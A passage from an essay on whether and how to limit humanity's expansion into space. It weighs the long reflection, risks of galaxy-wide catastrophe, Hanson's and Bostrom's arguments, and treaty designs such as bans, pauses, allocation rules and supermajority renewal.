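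A reader of that essay replied that humanity should reflect while it expands, because long chains of reasoning go wrong unless people test them against experience. This is a good argument for a Moon base, which would teach people something about governing settlements while they could still change course, but not for a mass launch of self-replicating probes, where the lessons would come too late to act on.

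Lukas Gloor, whom MichaelA also quotes, has a more serious objection. He argues that the usual case for keeping options open assumes wise and careful people will be in charge when the choice is made. If they are, most bad futures will already have been avoided. The bigger danger is that something goes wrong before then, and a plan to reflect later does nothing to prevent that.

### Scattered settlements

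The long reflection is meant to prevent moral mistakes, but another argument for waiting is that spreading out could be catastrophic even if everyone meant well. Stone (2025), in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, points out that some disasters could destroy a whole galactic civilisation. For example, someone might build self-replicating machines that hunt down life, or trigger vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a more stable state that would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. Physicists don't know whether vacuum decay is possible, and Stone guesses there is a 50% chance that it is.

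Against an asteroid or a nuclear war, having more settlements makes humanity safer. Against disasters that spread everywhere, each extra settlement is another place where someone might start one. If each of N star systems has a chance p of doing so in any thousand years, the chance that it has happened after t thousand years is

1 − (1 − p)^(Nt).

If each of 100 million systems has a one-in-a-billion chance per thousand years, this comes to about 10% after 1,000 years, 63% after 10,000 and more than 99.99% after 100,000.

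The result depends on p staying constant. If settlements learned to prevent such disasters and p halved every thousand years, the total probability would never rise above about 18%. Stone's conclusion that catastrophe is almost inevitable therefore assumes that prevention will never improve enough to stop the total from approaching 100%, which nobody can know.

Stone also worries about settlements where enormous numbers of people suffer and nobody can help them. If star systems are easier to defend than to attack, outsiders could not remove a regime that tortured its own population. If attacking is easier, every settlement is at risk from its worst neighbour. Stone expects attackers to have the advantage eventually.

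Stone concludes that governments should ban interstellar travel until someone has designed a system of government that could prevent these disasters. The system would have to spread at least as fast as the settlers, know every way a disaster could happen, detect anyone who began to cause one, and be able to stop them. It would also have to be impossible to overthrow and able to deal with any aliens. Stone compares some of these requirements to a description of God and admits that the system has "very authoritarian vibes". A government that nobody could overthrow would itself be an extreme form of lock-in.

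The philosopher Émile P. Torres reaches a similar conclusion by drawing on Thomas Hobbes, who thought that people without a common government would end up in a war of all against all. According to Philosophical Disquisitions' *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018), Torres would choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, and so would not settle space. A reply, *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, finds the Hobbesian picture largely flawed. Torres's decision rule is also a weak guide here, because staying on one planet has terrible worst cases too, including extinction.

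In *Dark Skies* (2020), Daniel Deudney argues that expansion into space would bring unacceptable risks of a war between planets that destroys civilisation, and of totalitarian government both on Earth and in space. Technology meant to protect Earth from asteroids could add to the danger. 80,000 Hours notes that anything able to push an asteroid away from Earth could also make it easier to push one towards it, and quotes a warning by Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro that building such a system too early could create a greater danger than the asteroids.

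Crawford, in *Brightening the Skies*, takes the risks Deudney describes seriously but thinks better institutions could reduce them. He suggests a stronger United Nations or a world space agency, and eventually a federation of planets. A federation divides power between levels of government, so it would be less likely than Stone's system to become a tyranny. But it would also be less able to stop a determined member from doing something catastrophic.

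### A government strong enough to stop everyone

The economist Robin Hanson argues against the long reflection in *Long Reflection Is Crazy Bad Idea* (2021), on his blog Overcoming Bias. He says ordinary life is full of changes that would be impractical to reverse, because many small choices build on one another over decades. Preventing all such changes for centuries, he argues, would require a world government far more intrusive than one that only had to prevent nuclear war. People would get used to a static world, and many would come to think it ideal. If ending the arrangement required a strong consensus, a small group could keep it going forever by vetoing any attempt to end it.

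This objection is strong against a general freeze but weaker against Ord's version, and Hanson himself allows that slowing change in a few areas for a limited time might be possible. But somebody would still have to decide which acts count as irreversible, and they could stop almost anything by calling it permanent.

Some of the disagreement is about values. In the discussion *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, one reader argued that even an endless reflection would be better than AI destroying humanity, and that people lived in fairly static societies for most of history. Hanson answered that he would prefer an unregulated economy of emulated human minds to an eternal reflection. Someone who wants the future to reflect present human values has much more reason to accept the risk of stagnation.

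Enforcing limits makes the problem worse. In *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict*, also on Overcoming Bias, Hanson argues that a central authority would want either to ban colonies or to control them tightly, and that a single group of colonists who escaped and kept expanding could undo all its other successes. That risk gives the authority a reason to watch everyone indefinitely.

A ruler might also want a ban on settlement for selfish reasons. *Governments Might Prefer Bringing Resources Back to the Solar System* suggests that a government might bring materials home instead of sending settlers, because the settlers' values could drift from its own. Such a government could present its monopoly as caution. To prevent this, a limit on settlement would also have to cover the government's own mining.

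*Liberalism Forever* (2026) argues that markets and democracy would still work in the far future, partly because democracies can correct their errors. It calls the long reflection "faint-heartedly liberal" because implementing it risks illiberalism. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* adds that restricting physical progress could damage people's ability to make the moral progress that waiting is meant to allow.

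Scattering might therefore protect diversity. MacAskill's Forethought essay on path dependence notes that competition from outsiders has historically forced societies to change, and that a world government would face none. Independent settlements could try different ways of living, and no single ruler could control them all. But escape might be harder than on Earth, and 80,000 Hours warns that people under a bad regime in space might find it impossible to reach a friendlier one. Scattering also protects diversity only if many different groups get to go, and an unregulated race wouldn't guarantee that, since the fastest launcher might settle most of the places worth having.

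AI enforcement would make a limit especially hard to end. A treaty could include a procedure for ending it, but voters might no longer be able to change their minds. MacAskill expects most future beings to be AIs whose preferences someone has chosen, and he thinks people will probably be able to choose their children's preferences too. If a government designed its successors to approve of the treaty, they would renew it every time, even in free and fair votes. Keeping a limit reversible would then also require rules about who may design voters, an issue that extends far beyond space.

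### The cost of delay

Waiting also wastes energy, since stars burn whether or not anyone uses them. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom tries to estimate the loss for the Virgo Supercluster, a group of galaxies that includes ours and has roughly 10¹³ stars. If each star could support ten billion people, a century's delay would mean 10²³ fewer lives, or more than ten trillion per second. If people could live as computer simulations, the loss would be about 10³⁸ lives a century.

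Bostrom concludes that anyone who wants as many good lives as possible should care far more about safety than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so delaying settlement by a few years or decades wastes only a tiny fraction of what they offer, while a disaster that prevented settlement would waste all of it. If the usable period is a billion years, each year of delay loses a billionth of the total. Reducing the risk of permanent failure by one percentage point is then worth a delay of ten million years.

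On the same figures, a 10,000-year reflection would lose one part in 100,000 of the future's value. It would easily be worth that loss if it improved the outcome by even a hundredth of a percent. But if the limit had more than a one in 100,000 chance of becoming permanent, that chance would lose more expected value than the 10,000-year wait. Bostrom counts anything that permanently and drastically curtails humanity's potential as an existential risk, alongside extinction, and a ban that never ended would qualify. So his argument favours safety, but it doesn't settle whether a ban is safe. It implies that the chance of a limit never ending matters far more than how long the limit is meant to last.

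The calculation assumes that future lives would be worth living and that a good life counts equally whenever it happens. People who care mainly about those who already exist may reach a different answer. Bostrom accepts that they have a reason to want speed as well as safety if some people alive today might live long enough to benefit from settlement. A leader who expected AI to cure ageing would have the same reason to hurry, and would probably be hard to persuade with arguments about the next billion years.

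### Whether early rules would matter

80,000 Hours thinks very powerful AI would probably arrive before widespread settlement beyond Earth, and could change the political order so much that earlier rules for space became irrelevant. For example, a country that dominated the world could ignore a treaty, and a superintelligence that shared human values could probably write a better one quickly. On this view, people who want to influence the long-term future should work on AI rather than on rules for space.

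The objection is right if one power or one AI system wins on Earth. On the informal guess that the contest has a 30% chance of being decided in the solar system, the objection reduces the value of rules for space by about 70%. That is a good reason to put AI first, but not to neglect space entirely, especially as 80,000 Hours knew of fewer than five people studying how to govern it with the very long term in mind.

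Earlier rules could also influence whoever wins. MacAskill imagines the United States reaching superintelligence first and building AI-enforced institutions on its constitution. Its drafters in 1787 would then have shaped the far future without knowing anything about AI. A habit of restraint in space might likewise survive if the eventual winner already had it.

Another objection is that later decisions will gradually erase the effects of early rules. Many people who believe this make an exception for extinction because it is permanent. MacAskill doubts that extinction is so special. He thinks it more likely than not that another species would rebuild civilisation if humans died out and most other mammals survived, and puts the chance that aliens would eventually settle this part of the universe at around 50% if nobody else did. If both chances are 50%, there is a 75% chance that another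 civilisation would replace ours, so preventing extinction mostly affects who will live here. Similarly, anyone who wants to prevent an AI takeover because an AI civilisation would be worse already believes that who gains control now can have predictable effects that last a very long time.

MacAskill compares history to a roulette wheel, which is unpredictable while it spins but eventually stops with the ball in one slot. Advanced AI might stop the wheel by removing most of the causes of past upheavals. He expects about a third of the uncertainty about how good the future will be to disappear this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or AI takeover, but he gives no calculation for this estimate, which is a judgement.

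His argument is stronger for events, such as the first division of the stars, than for treaties. A treaty signed in 2027 can have effects that last as long only if it survives until that division and influences it.

80,000 Hours also raises the opposite worry, that rules written now could lock in something worse than people would write later. Rules that don't last can't lock in a mistake, so the two objections partly cancel, but they might apply to different rules. A rule that suits the strongest states, such as one that lets miners keep whatever they dig up, will probably last because those states will defend it, while one that restrains them is less likely to. This would be the worst combination for latecomers, and it is a reason to be more careful about early permissions than about early restrictions.

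### Bans, pauses and allocations

People who argue about "limits" often mean different things by the word. A ban forbids expansion with no end date. A pause forbids it until a fixed date. An allocation rule allows expansion but sets who may have what. The table shows how far each objection applies.

| Objection | Ban | Pause | Allocation rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| It might never end | Applies fully | Applies if the parties keep extending it | The shares may last even after the rule has gone |
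| It needs intrusive policing | For as long as the ban lasts | Until the end date | Mainly until every owner has reached its share |
| It forgoes value | Possibly nearly all of it | Very little, on Bostrom's figures | Hardly any |
| It fixes a moral mistake | Only if staying at home is the mistake | Leaves the question open | Applies fully |
| It does not stop scattered settlements from causing a disaster | Does not apply while the ban holds | Applies after the end date | Applies fully |

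Hanson's objection is therefore mostly to bans, and much of it doesn't apply to a pause. But a pause does little to address Stone's worry, because it ends on a set date even if no one has worked out how to govern a galaxy.

Allocation gives the most to people who want to leave, and is the hardest to correct. In an interview collected by MichaelA, MacAskill considers dividing the universe equally among ten billion people, perhaps a thousand galaxies each, and letting them trade. He thinks the outcome would be pretty good, but worries that many owners might miss the right answer if there is one. Stone would have more reason to worry, since any of the ten billion independent owners could cause a disaster that spreads to everyone.

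### Keeping a limit reversible

An expiry date is the simplest protection against a limit that nobody can end, because the limit ends unless people renew it. But a state that is impatient to expand can wait, and build machinery to use as soon as the limit expires. Frequent expiry is also hard to combine with a long reflection. A limit with twenty-year terms would need 499 renewals to last 10,000 years. Even if each renewal had a 99.9% chance of passing, the limit would have only about a 61% chance of lasting that long.

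Requiring a supermajority could make a limit easier or harder to end, depending on whether the vote is to renew the limit or to end it. Suppose all 118 parties to the Outer Space Treaty joined. If renewal needed two-thirds of them, or 79 votes, any 40 states could end the limit by refusing. If ending it needed two-thirds, any 40 could keep it forever, which is what Hanson fears. Supermajority renewal makes a permanent limit less likely, but a state that wanted to expand would need to win over only 39 others, and a rich one might be able to buy their votes. Ord suggests requiring a large supermajority to approve each irreversible act instead. A small group could still block settlement indefinitely under his rule, but not much else.

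A right of exit protects a party that comes to regret joining, but whoever leaves first gets a head start, as with the Outer Space Treaty's notice period. A treaty limiting expansion could remove that advantage by releasing every party on the day the first one leaves, but then any one party could end the limit for everyone. If AI systems enforced the treaty, they would have to stop when ordered to, and each country would need to be sure that its rivals couldn't give the order secretly. A right of exit also works badly when the treaty limits acts that nobody can undo, such as launching probes.

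A narrow limit needs a less powerful enforcer. A limit on self-copying machines and on missions beyond the Solar System would still allow Moon bases, telescopes and nearly all present business, and it would be close to the limited slowing that Hanson thinks might be possible. But it would do nothing about a contest on Earth, or about the asteroid weapons that make the wars Deudney describes more dangerous. Narrow limits can also grow. MacAskill warns that committing only to some minimal moral norms might lead step by step to a much more thorough lock-in. The parties could guard against this by requiring a new treaty for every extension, but they would then be slow to respond when someone invented a way around the old one.
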